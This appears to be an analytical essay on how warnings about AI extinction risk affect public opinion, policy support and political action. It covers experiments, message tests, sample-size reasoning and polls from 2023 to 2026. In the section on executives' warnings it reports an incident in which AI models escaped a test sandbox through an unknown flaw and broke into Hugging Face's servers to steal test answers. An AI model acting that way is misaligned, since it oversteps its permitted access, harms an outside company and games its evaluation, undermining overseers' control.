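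A newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), found a possible drawback of warnings. It mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms matters, for example by writing that a system "thinks", and found that it made little or no difference. Between January and May 2026, the researchers also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms. One excerpt warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The researchers excluded three people who did badly on a reading test, which left 97.

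These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if their opinion had changed than if it had not. They also became less confident that testing can make AI systems safe, and here the data were 37 times more likely if their confidence had changed. The data were inconclusive about whether their views changed on the possibility of humans losing control of AI, the subject closest to extinction.

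Confidence in testing is a form of response efficacy. A warning that weakens it could make readers like Maria, who thought a testing law would work, doubt the law as Tom did. They might then support a pause or a ban instead, or give up. Hou and colleagues did not ask which policies people supported.

The fall in confidence may not be real, though. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the packet, and everyone got the two sets in the same order. If the later questions were harder to agree with, confidence would seem to fall whatever people had read. The other 718 participants answered the same two sets of questions but read neutral explanations of chatbots or recommendation systems, so comparing the Doomsday readers with them would help show whether the questions caused the fall. The published test only compares the Doomsday readers'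 answers before and after reading. The question about AI's effect on society was identical both times, so that result is much more reliable.

### Which findings of "no difference" mean anything?

The Oxford experiment found no significant difference in support for a regulator between fear and hope messages. Whether campaigners can therefore reasonably use either depends on how large a difference the experiment could have detected, which can be calculated with a short formula.

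Measured in standard deviations, the gap between two group averages has a standard error of √(2/n), where n is the number of people in each group. The standard error is the typical amount by which chance moves the result. For a gap to count as significant at the usual 5 per cent level, it has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an experiment to have an 80 per cent chance of clearing that bar, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding the two gives d = 2.80 × √(2/n), which rearranges to:

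people per group ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.1 therefore takes about 1,570 people in each group, four times the 390 needed for an effect of 0.2. The formula also gives the smallest effect that an experiment of a given size can reliably detect.

| Comparison | People per group | Smallest effect it can reliably detect, d |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, existential headlines against none, June 2024 | about 1,200 | 0.11 at best |
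| Hoes and Gilardi, the same, February 2024 | about 750 | 0.14 at best |
| Article about AI's risks against a definition, May 2024 | 877 and 1,330 | 0.12 |
| Oxford, one article against another, 2023 | about 300 | 0.23 |
| Georgiadis, one video or article against another, 2023 | 50 | 0.56 |
| AI Impacts, one argument against another, 2024 | about 45 | 0.59 |

The Oxford experiment could detect the effect of reading an article because reading about AI risk is very different from reading nothing, but two articles about the same danger differ much less. If hope really beat fear by 0.1 standard deviations, an experiment with 300 people in each group would find a significant difference only about 23 per cent of the time. The finding of "no significant difference" is therefore very weak evidence against a small advantage. An experiment of this size would miss even a difference of 0.22, the gap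 between health messages with and without an efficacy statement in Tannenbaum's meta-analysis, about one time in four.

AI Impacts' ranking of its arguments is even weaker. With only about 45 people for each argument, the ranking would probably change if Grace and Young ran the poll again. That includes the low rank of the argument from expert opinion, even though the 5 per cent figure offers a neat explanation for it.

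The distraction test gave the most informative negative result. It had enough participants that it would probably have detected a large fall in concern, and Hoes and Gilardi repeated it after the May study had supported the critics.

Before-and-after surveys need fewer people because each participant is compared with themselves, so the Harvard event could produce a highly significant result (P < 0.001) from 89 people. A bigger audience would have made the estimate more precise, but the survey would still have lacked a comparison group.

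Testing whether a warning works on one group but not another takes a larger sample than testing whether it works overall. To compare an extinction warning's effect on Republicans and Democrats, researchers estimate the effect in each party and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses half the sample, and the difference combines the errors of both. Detecting a difference of 0.1 between the parties therefore takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.1, or roughly 6,300 for each message.

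Few experiments are this large, partly because of the cost. In its funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 people for tests with eight conditions each. At that price per person, recruitment for a rerun of the Oxford experiment, with 1,570 people in each of its four groups, would cost about $52,000, almost as much as the $52,750 Social Change Lab requested for its whole project.

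## Do extinction warnings move people to act as much as warnings about jobs and children?

Believing that AI could end humanity seems to do little to make people treat AI as a political priority. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

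A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. About 2 per cent, or some 60 people, thought extinction likely and did rank it there. So AI was a top issue for about 7 per cent of voters who expected extinction (2 ÷ 27) and for between 5 and 6 per cent of everyone else (4 ÷ 73). Rounding could shift the first figure by a few points, but voters who expect extinction hardly seem to rank AI higher than other voters do.

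Voters who call extinction likely but leave it out of their top two issues aren't necessarily irrational. People worried about rent or health care can quickly use up both choices. Some voters may expect extinction in 200 years, and others may be fatalists who see no point in asking a politician to prevent it. Some probably ticked "likely" without much thought.

Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical until voters see AI's impact in their own lives. Jain compared AI with abortion. Ending Roe v. Wade, the ruling that protected abortion rights nationwide, was always unpopular, but polls didn't show how much it would hurt Republicans until it happened in 2022. If AI follows the same pattern, an event could move voters to act when years of warnings have not.

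AI's low rank may also be changing. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* reports another survey in which AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues but had risen in importance more than any other.

### Which warnings do people find most compelling?

Campaigners could respond to this gap by talking about AI harms that voters already care about. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues, most of whom work for the Seismic Foundation or the Centre for Future Generations, compared such harms with extinction in a forced-choice test of 18 messages. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. People tended to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk scored lowest.

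In the paper's detailed results, existential risk ranked last or second-last of six themes in most groups, and fourth among people aged 18 to 24. It is nevertheless described in the abstract as the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

Each message appeared about 3,500 times (1,063 people × 15 questions × 4 messages ÷ 18). A simple way to score one is:

score = share of appearances where people picked it as most compelling − share where they picked it as least compelling

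People choosing at random would pick each message as best 25 per cent of the time and as worst 25 per cent of the time, so each would score zero. A message that people pick as best in 20 per cent of its appearances and as worst in 35 per cent scores −15.

A dull message and a divisive one can get the same score. A message that people pick as best 40 per cent of the time and as worst 40 per cent of the time scores zero, and so does one that they pick as best and worst 10 per cent of the time each. But the divisive message might be far more useful to a campaign, because a few thousand committed people can fill a politician's inbox. Extinction messages could have a small, passionate audience that doesn't show up in an average.

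The test only ranks messages against one another, so even the top-scoring theme might not get anyone to sign anything. The researchers' focus groups give some reason to suspect this. Participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected politics with the risk to their own job and often thought retraining was their responsibility.

Trippenbach and colleagues are self-described advocates who want the public to demand policies that reduce AI risk, including catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious motive to make extinction messages look weak. But they wrote the messages themselves, and they present the test as validating a case against extinction messages that they had already made on psychological grounds.

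Extinction also ranked last in a British trial that used a different method. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post by a tech founder who wants campaigners to lead with other harms, reports on Social Change Lab's March 2026 experiment. Social Change Lab randomly assigned people to read about different AI harms and combined their answers into an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14.

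These scores rank the harms but don't show how many more people would act on one than on another. If the researchers stretched the scale so that the top harm scored 100, a modest difference could look large. Jobs also came first in the American test but did much worse than the environment in the British trial. Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include an environmental theme, and jobs might not have come first in America if they had.

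Outside surveys, the same post contrasts two campaigns. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its biggest protest so far, in London in February 2026. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a proposed data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was cancelled. The comparison is a little unfair because signing a petition is much easier than travelling to a march. But people who live near a proposed data centre know exactly what they want, whom to ask, and that asking might work. Extinction warnings rarely give people that sense of efficacy, which may matter more than how frightening the danger is.

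### Why might extinction messages score badly?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations, which they acknowledge they have inferred from research in other fields.

One explanation is that people avoid reminders of death. This relies on terror management theory, whose best-known effect other laboratories have failed to reproduce. It also doesn't fit the team's own results well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than messages about inequality, although such weapons kill on a huge scale. Google searches about AI and suicide also rose sharply after news reports about the deaths of two American teenagers, Sewell Setzer III and Adam Raine, so stories about death can attract a lot of attention.

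Another explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate anything that keeps doubling. Suppose an AI system's abilities double every six months. After five years they will be 1,024 times their starting level, but someone who expects every six-month gain to be the same size as the first would guess 11 times. This bias could well make a story about AI rapidly improving itself feel unrealistic. That might explain why some people don't believe in the danger, but not why even those who do rarely make it a priority, as The Argument's poll found.

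The last explanation is the self-reference effect: people remember information better when they connect it with themselves. Few people can connect a superintelligence with anything in their own lives. This explanation fits the success of messages about jobs and children better, although the original research was about memory rather than politics. But the people who responded most strongly to both themes were over 65 with adult children, and most people that age don't have a job. People without children also ranked the messages about children second.

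These people share a concern for others, one of three things that moved people from worry to action in Social Change Lab's trial. The other two were harm happening now and anger, the only emotion that predicted action. If concern for others is what prompts action, an extinction message about the reader's grandchildren might work better than one about humanity, and this would be easy to test.

### Do warnings about jobs lead to action?

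Warnings about jobs may not achieve much on their own, even if they move people more than warnings about extinction do. The best evidence comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues' *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), a discussion paper from the ROCKWOOL Foundation Berlin. They surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A randomly chosen comparison group read nothing. The others read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced three-paragraph statement about automation and AI by a fictitious politician.

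The pessimistic politician predicted worse working conditions and fewer jobs, and promised to protect workers. The optimistic one predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote the technology. The balanced one combined both messages, and none of the three mentioned extinction.

In the comparison group, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI, and 45 per cent were willing to sign one of three petitions on Change.org. The table shows how much each statement changed these shares, in percentage points.

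| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

The pessimistic statement, the closest to a warning, made people more likely to want intervention but no more willing to sign. Only the optimistic and balanced statements reduced willingness to sign, so the paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is too broad. With groups of this size, though, a change of less than about 2.5 points would not have been significant, so the pessimistic statement could have had a small effect in either direction.

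Fatigue could explain part of the fall. People who read a statement had to answer questions about it correctly before they could continue, and the comparison group didn't. If that work put people off signing, the pessimistic statement may have offset some of that effect. Battiston and colleagues instead suggest that the statements moved people away from the strongly optimistic and pessimistic petitions, either to the balanced one or to signing none.

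Nearly 43 per cent of the sample said they intended to sign, but only about 3 per cent signed on the website, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said yes. The survey company would not let the researchers put the link next to the question, so people only saw it at the end. In Social Change Lab's trial, by contrast, more than a quarter of participants signed a real petition. With a gap that large, the convenience of the link probably matters at least as much as the wording of the warning.

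The effects on opinion didn't last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no differences in policy views between the groups (P = 0.80 for wanting intervention). In the meantime, Donald Trump had won the American election and the German government had fallen, and these events may have outweighed the effect of reading a few paragraphs.

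The statements changed what people thought politicians should do, but didn't clearly change people's estimates of their own chance of losing their jobs. This suggests that people worry about what AI will do to workers in general rather than to themselves, which is another reason to doubt the self-reference explanation.

### Would the resulting laws reduce the risk of extinction?

Trippenbach and colleagues argue that campaigners who care most about extinction may still choose to talk about other harms, in the hope that the resulting laws will help with both. Outrage over chatbots and teenage suicide could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Regulators could later use the same powers against catastrophic risks. But they warn that the outrage could lead only to age limits for chatbots.

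*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites a British case in which a narrow complaint led to a broad law. After Molly Russell died, her father spoke publicly about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had pushed to her, and a coroner later recorded that online content had contributed to her death. The Online Safety Act that followed gave platforms general duties to moderate content and verify ages. Ofcom, the existing communications regulator, enforces these duties through codes that it can extend. The post calls the step from narrow harms to frontier AI the least proven part of its argument.

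I would expect the step to be harder for jobs than for children.

 

The remedies people have in mind for job losses are mostly economic. The list that Battiston and colleagues offered included a higher minimum wage, a universal income, training and a tax on robots, and none of these would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. A law that protects children from chatbots at least requires someone to test the chatbots. Job loss scored highest in the American message test, but its remedies may do the least to prevent a catastrophe.

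### Executives' warnings and a real incident

A campaign can also start with familiar harms and then move on to catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes an attempt to do this with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel from moment to moment as they listen to a message. The focus groups were small and had no comparison group, so they are better for suggesting ideas than for measuring effects.

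The script began with current problems such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children, then covered future catastrophes and finally remedies. In the first round, it cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Many people might reasonably wonder why anyone would keep building something they say could kill everyone.

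Between the two rounds, details emerged of a real incident. OpenAI (2026) reported that during an internal test of hacking ability, several of its models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their isolated test environment, then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers.

For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of this incident. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the account had a sizeable persuasive effect and that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as implausible fearmongering. In the 63-country climate experiment, too, belief increased most among people who were told about recent disasters in their own region.

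But the new script also acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better. Any of the changes could have helped. An experiment that randomly assigned people to hear about the executives or the incident, with everything else the same, would show how much the incident mattered.

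The incident is also weaker evidence of extinction risk than its effect on the audience might suggest. It showed that models can escape a test environment and attack a real company without being told to. According to OpenAI, the models were fixated on solving the test, which is alarming but far from trying to take control. A campaigner who leaves out OpenAI's explanation may persuade more people at first but lose them when they read the details.

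Engagious also found that first-round participants supported all six policies it proposed, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. If people already support the policies, a frightening message can add little support. It might still make them care more, but the dial ratings don't measure that.

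Participants' objections were about response efficacy, meaning whether the remedies would work, and a scarier message would not address them. Conservatives distrusted bureaucracy and preferred specific measures to "more regulation". Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

### Making a distant danger personal

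Few people will experience an AI disaster before they have to decide what to do about it. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to give people something like the experience of a disaster in advance, although they did not test this on AI risk. Their system asks people about their lives, invents a personal scenario and helps them write a story about it by suggesting the next few words. In one experiment with 1,007 participants, those using the system wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to science funding. In the other, with 894 participants, they wrote about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted their daily lives.

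The comparison groups either read a story written by experts or used the same system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effects in standard deviations.

| Topic | Comparison | How close the issue felt | Support for policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
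| Satellite attacks | Expert story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite attacks | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

Writing the story made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it changed policy views much more for satellites than for science funding. Making a danger feel personal is therefore not enough to change policy views. Ashkinaze and colleagues expected a bigger effect for satellites because the subject is less polarised. They also used a more detailed set of policy questions in the second experiment, which could explain some of the difference.

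Familiarity seems to matter as well. In the science experiment, people who knew little about the subject became more supportive (0.32 compared with the expert story), while the views of people who knew more hardly changed. This may help explain why letters from an imagined future child did not increase parents' support for climate policy, since most people had already formed an opinion about it. The method might work better for AI because many people are still forming their opinions.

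Extinction is a difficult subject for this kind of story, though, because nobody can imagine living through it as they could a satellite failure. A writer would have to focus on the months before, when hospitals stop working or a government loses control of its systems. That would make the danger concrete, but the story would be more about the disruption than about extinction. Writing the story also took each person about six minutes, so campaigners would need people to volunteer far more attention than they give a headline.

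### Stories for legislators

Stories can also influence legislators directly, without moving millions of voters. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly varied whether the email contained a story, expert information or only basic facts about the think tank. One story was about competition with China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

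Legislators who received a story were 30 per cent more likely to engage than those who received only the basic facts, and expert information worked about equally well. If 10 in 100 legislators engaged after receiving the basic facts, for example, 13 in 100 would engage after receiving a story. Engaging meant clicking on the story or fact sheet, or signing up for or attending a webinar, not sponsoring or voting for a bill.

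Emails about economic competition and emails about social and ethical harm did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party. None of the stories was about extinction, and the experiment ran a year before ChatGPT, when most legislators had heard much less about AI. But the result suggests that a story about one wrongly arrested man can hold a politician's attention as well as a story about national power.

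Legislators in states that had not passed AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, whichever kind of message they received. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions also engaged much more, so a campaign that relies on email will tend to miss the legislators who have the least help understanding AI.

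## What happened to public opinion as AI warnings grew louder?

By September 2026, some of the loudest warnings about AI came from the people building it. According to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had all called for slower development. In a poll reported in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 69 per cent of Americans said they had followed news of AI companies making such calls.

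Pollsters have asked about AI throughout this period, but few of their questions can show a trend. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned in September 2026 that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". In April 2023, YouGov (2023) found 46 per cent concerned about AI causing "the end of the human race on Earth". More people will worry about a potential threat than about the end itself, so these polls can't show how much of the 27-point difference is a change in opinion.

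### Questions that pollsters have repeated

Fear of extinction from AI seems to have declined for a year and a half after the best-known warning, the 2023 extinction statement. On 3 April 2023, before the statement came out, YouGov found that 46 per cent of 20,810 American adults were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question on 20 November, after the statement, the share was 43 per cent of 1,989 adults. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* summarises a survey from a year later with almost the same question, in which 36 per cent of 1,110 adults were concerned.

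Public concern about AI ending humanity has since risen, but not among everyone. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned in 2023. By September 2026, liberals were far more worried, while conservatives' concern had barely changed.

Since November 2021, Pew Research Center (2026) has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, with slightly different wording in the first survey. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports shorter poll series on regulation and on AI's importance as an issue.

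| What people said | Earlier polls | Latest poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42% (2023) | 61% (September 2026) |
| The same, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (September 2026) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 38% (December 2022), 52% (August 2023), 51% (2024), 50% (2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 64% (August 2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
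| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters) | 36% (August 2026) | 39% (September 2026) |
| Want more regulation of AI (Navigator Research) | 60% (December 2025) | 66% (October 2026) |
| AI is a top-five priority for the president and Congress (Navigator Research) | 7% (December 2025), 11% (August 2026), 16% (September) | 21% (October 2026) |

Pew's figure rose 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT came out and has hardly moved since. This is consistent with YouGov's result, because someone can be calm about AI in daily life and still fear a catastrophe. Pew also asked its question in June 2026, before the September warnings. Its newest release, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), came out on 29 October but uses the June interviews.

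The three-point rise in the Reuters series could easily be chance, since the September poll had a margin of error of plus or minus three points. The share of people choosing AI as a priority tripled in ten months, which is too large a rise to be chance, but AI still ranks far below the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose.

### What Americans wanted in autumn 2026

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans wanted companies to slow AI development, and fewer wanted them to stop it. It also reports that most people worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In the Reuters poll, 55 per cent thought slower development would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64 per cent thought development was too fast and only 8 per cent thought it was too slow.

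Support for safety rules was higher still. Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 per cent were opposed. Of the 73 per cent who were concerned about human survival, about half were "very" concerned. But when people had to choose, 52 per cent worried more about humans using AI to do harm and 33 per cent about AI agents acting by themselves. Misuse seems to trouble more people than loss of control, which most readers took to be the message of the 2023 statement.

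Worry was growing outside the United States too. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings in September 2026.

The organisations that paid for these polls have different interests:

| Poll | Sponsor | Dates and sample |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Quinnipiac University | Published 30 September 2026 |
| Politico poll, in Anadolu Agency's report | Politico, which used the London firm Public First | 13–15 September, 2,064 adults |
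| Reuters/Ipsos, in Reuters' report | Reuters, with the polling firm Ipsos | Four days to 20 September, 1,277 adults |
| AP-NORC, in Labow's report | The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago | 24–28 September, 2,140 adults |
| CBS News | CBS News | Published 18 September |
| YouGov's extinction question | YouGov, a commercial pollster, for its own website | 2023 to September 2026 |
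| Pew Research Center | Mainly The Pew Charitable Trusts | 22–28 June, 3,488 adults |
| Navigator Research | Navigator Research, a progressive project that also advises on messages | Early October |

A poll sponsor's politics doesn't seem to have changed the basic result much. Navigator found that 66 per cent want more regulation. Rasmussen Reports, a pollster popular with conservatives, found in *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* that nearly two-thirds of voters want government regulation. But the sponsor chooses the questions, which can affect the answers a great deal.

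### How much does the wording matter?

Three polls taken within about four months produced very different results on extinction. In early summer, about a quarter of voters told The Argument that AI was likely to cause it. In September, 63 per cent told Politico's pollsters that there was at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity, and 73 per cent told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about it. Opinion may have shifted over the summer, but differences in the questions' wording probably explain most of the gap. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent could honestly answer that extinction is unlikely, that the risk is moderate and that they are concerned.

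The same thing happened in 2023. Eleven days after YouGov found 46 per cent concerned, the research group Rethink Priorities polled 2,444 American adults to try to replicate YouGov's results. Only about 9 per cent thought extinction at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22 per cent within fifty.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June through online panels that anyone can join. The institute, a think tank that favours regulation, paid for the poll, which deliberately asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways.

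| Question | For oversight | For the alternative, or opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation? | 78% | 8% |
| Support mandatory safety testing before release? | 71% | 13% |
| Focus on safety review or on AI's opportunities? | 69% | 19% |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch? | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review? | 65% | 22% |
| Support a formal review before release? | 65% | 19% |
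| Government-led or company-led standards? | 62% | 24% |
| Support federal national-security testing? | 59% | 23% |

Oversight won every time, so its majority doesn't depend on any single question. But the 19-point range reflects differences in the measures described as well as in the wording. "Mandatory standards" also did well partly because the institute's description mentioned preventing AI from creating bioweapons or escaping human control, so voters read a short catastrophe warning together with its remedy. The "no regulation" option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

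A cleaner test keeps the policy the same and changes only the alternative. The institute did this with a ban on local data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI. The ban won 57 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, and 38 per cent when the alternative came with guardrails. The gap was larger for a temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's systems. That ban won 63 per cent against no regulation and 21 per cent against mandatory standards, so a campaigner could accurately quote very different levels of support for the same policy.

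Some questions offered no alternative. The institute asked whether people agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 86 per cent did. People tend to agree with survey statements, and this one left out the cost of the switch and how it would be built, so the result shows a wish for an off switch more than support for a law requiring one.

Differences in wording can also create a false trend. In April 2023, 69 per cent of Americans told YouGov that they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In September 2026, only 48 per cent chose a pause in the Politico poll. But the 2023 question mentioned that 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause, while the 2026 question asked people to choose between a pause with no stated end and the benefits of continuing. Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll offered "slow down" as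 a middle option, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of their systems. These three polls are too different to show whether support for a pause has risen or fallen since 2023.

### Why did liberals and conservatives move apart?

In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which studies human psychology, found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. Most polls in 2026 have found a partisan gap, but its size depends heavily on the question asked.

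| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's risks are "very serious" (YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll with The Economist) | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Pause AI development (Anadolu Agency; 2024 Harris and Trump voters) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Want more regulation (Navigator Research) | 74% | 61% | 13 |
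| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity (Anadolu Agency; Harris and Trump voters) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Guaranteed off switch (AI Policy Institute) | 88% | 83% | 5 |
| Mandatory testing before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 72% | 0 |

The parties differ most on how alarmed to be and least on specific safety measures. Timing may explain part of this, since the AI Policy Institute polled in June and the others in September and October. If the pattern is real, it is good news for people who want testing laws, because Republicans support mandatory testing as much as Democrats do, even though they are less frightened.

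President Trump promotes AI as an economic priority, and on 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*, 2026). The gap between Democrats and Republicans is older than this remark. In February and March, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 46 per cent of Democrats and 37 per cent of Republicans were concerned. Trump made the remark while the Politico poll was under way, and 60 per cent of his voters in that poll still saw at least a moderate risk.

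Liberals have become more worried about AI since 2023, while conservatives haven't become less worried, so an explanation has to account for the change among liberals. Democratic politicians have taken up the issue. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quotes Senator Chris Van Hollen, who wanted to "pump the brakes until we have rules in place". Trump's promotion of AI may also have given liberals who dislike him an extra reason to distrust it. This would fit with 2023, when conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals under a Democratic president. But then conservatives should have become less worried once Trump took office, and they didn't. Perhaps the news made everyone more afraid and Trump's reassurance cancelled this out among his supporters. The polls can't separate these two effects.

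Trump's tone has since changed. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they don't leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). YouGov's September figures predate both statements, so repeating the question would help test whether conservatives take their cue from Trump. If they do, their concern should rise, unless they hear only his opposition to regulation.

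Voters don't clearly trust one party more than the other on AI. Labow reports that 23 per cent trusted Democrats more on the issue and 21 per cent trusted Republicans more, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports found a significant Democratic advantage among voters in the same month. The results may differ because Labow's figures cover all adults and include the option of trusting neither party.

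People who distrust regulation have a reason to doubt a danger that seems to call for it. Conservatives in the summer's dial tests objected to "more regulation" but liked specific measures, and Republicans in the AI Policy Institute's poll gave similar answers. This distrust explains the gap between conservatives and liberals on regulation better than the gap on fear. Conservatives already distrusted regulation in 2023, when they were as worried as liberals, so distrust can't by itself explain why the two groups' levels of worry later diverged. It could matter more now that people connect the warnings with actual bills.

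Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45 per cent who had none. In the Politico poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26 per cent called the warnings marketing. These results are compatible, because a person can accept that an executive is sincerely afraid and still not trust them to run the company safely.

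Distrust of the companies may even increase support for outside control. When Navigator asked people to pick up to three bodies they would trust to regulate AI, 48 per cent chose independent experts, 33 per cent chose a new federal agency, 21 per cent chose the AI companies and 21 per cent chose an international organisation. The 17 per cent who trusted none of them may respond to a warning from any source with fatalism rather than support for a law.

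None of these polls randomly varied who gave the warning, so they don't show whether conservatives would respond differently to a general or a pastor than to an AI executive. A survey experiment could test this cheaply by changing only the speaker's name.

### Did the warnings cause the change?

A trend can't show that, because no comparison group missed the warnings. Pollsters also interview different people each time, and some people who called themselves moderate in 2023 may call themselves liberal now. Most importantly, several other things happened as the warnings grew louder, and any of them could have made people more worried:

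- **Incidents.** The OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face stayed in the news during the September warnings, so worry about one is hard to separate from worry about the other.
- **Job fears.** The share of Americans expecting AI to reduce jobs rose by seven points in under two years. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, connects growing concern among the young with work. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern was losing jobs, including his own, to AI.
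- **Data-centre disputes.** Noise and other local effects became an issue in the 2026 midterm elections. A person who is angry about a building site may give gloomier answers about AI in general.
- **Experience.** In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 72 per cent of adults had used a major AI tool, up from 50 per cent in November 2024. This may have worked in the opposite direction, since Navigator found that 26 per cent of frequent users were more anxious than hopeful, against 58 per cent of people who rarely or never use AI.

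Job fears and data centres don't obviously make people expect extinction, so they explain the general gloom better than they explain YouGov's result. AI incidents are a stronger alternative explanation for that result. But the effects of incidents and warnings overlap, because incidents make warnings more believable and warnings influence how people interpret incidents.

The timing suggests that louder warnings don't always produce more fear. Concern about extinction was no higher six months after the 2023 statement and apparently lower a year after that. What made 2026 different may have been the incidents, the executives' calls for a slowdown, the president's enthusiasm or the amount of coverage.

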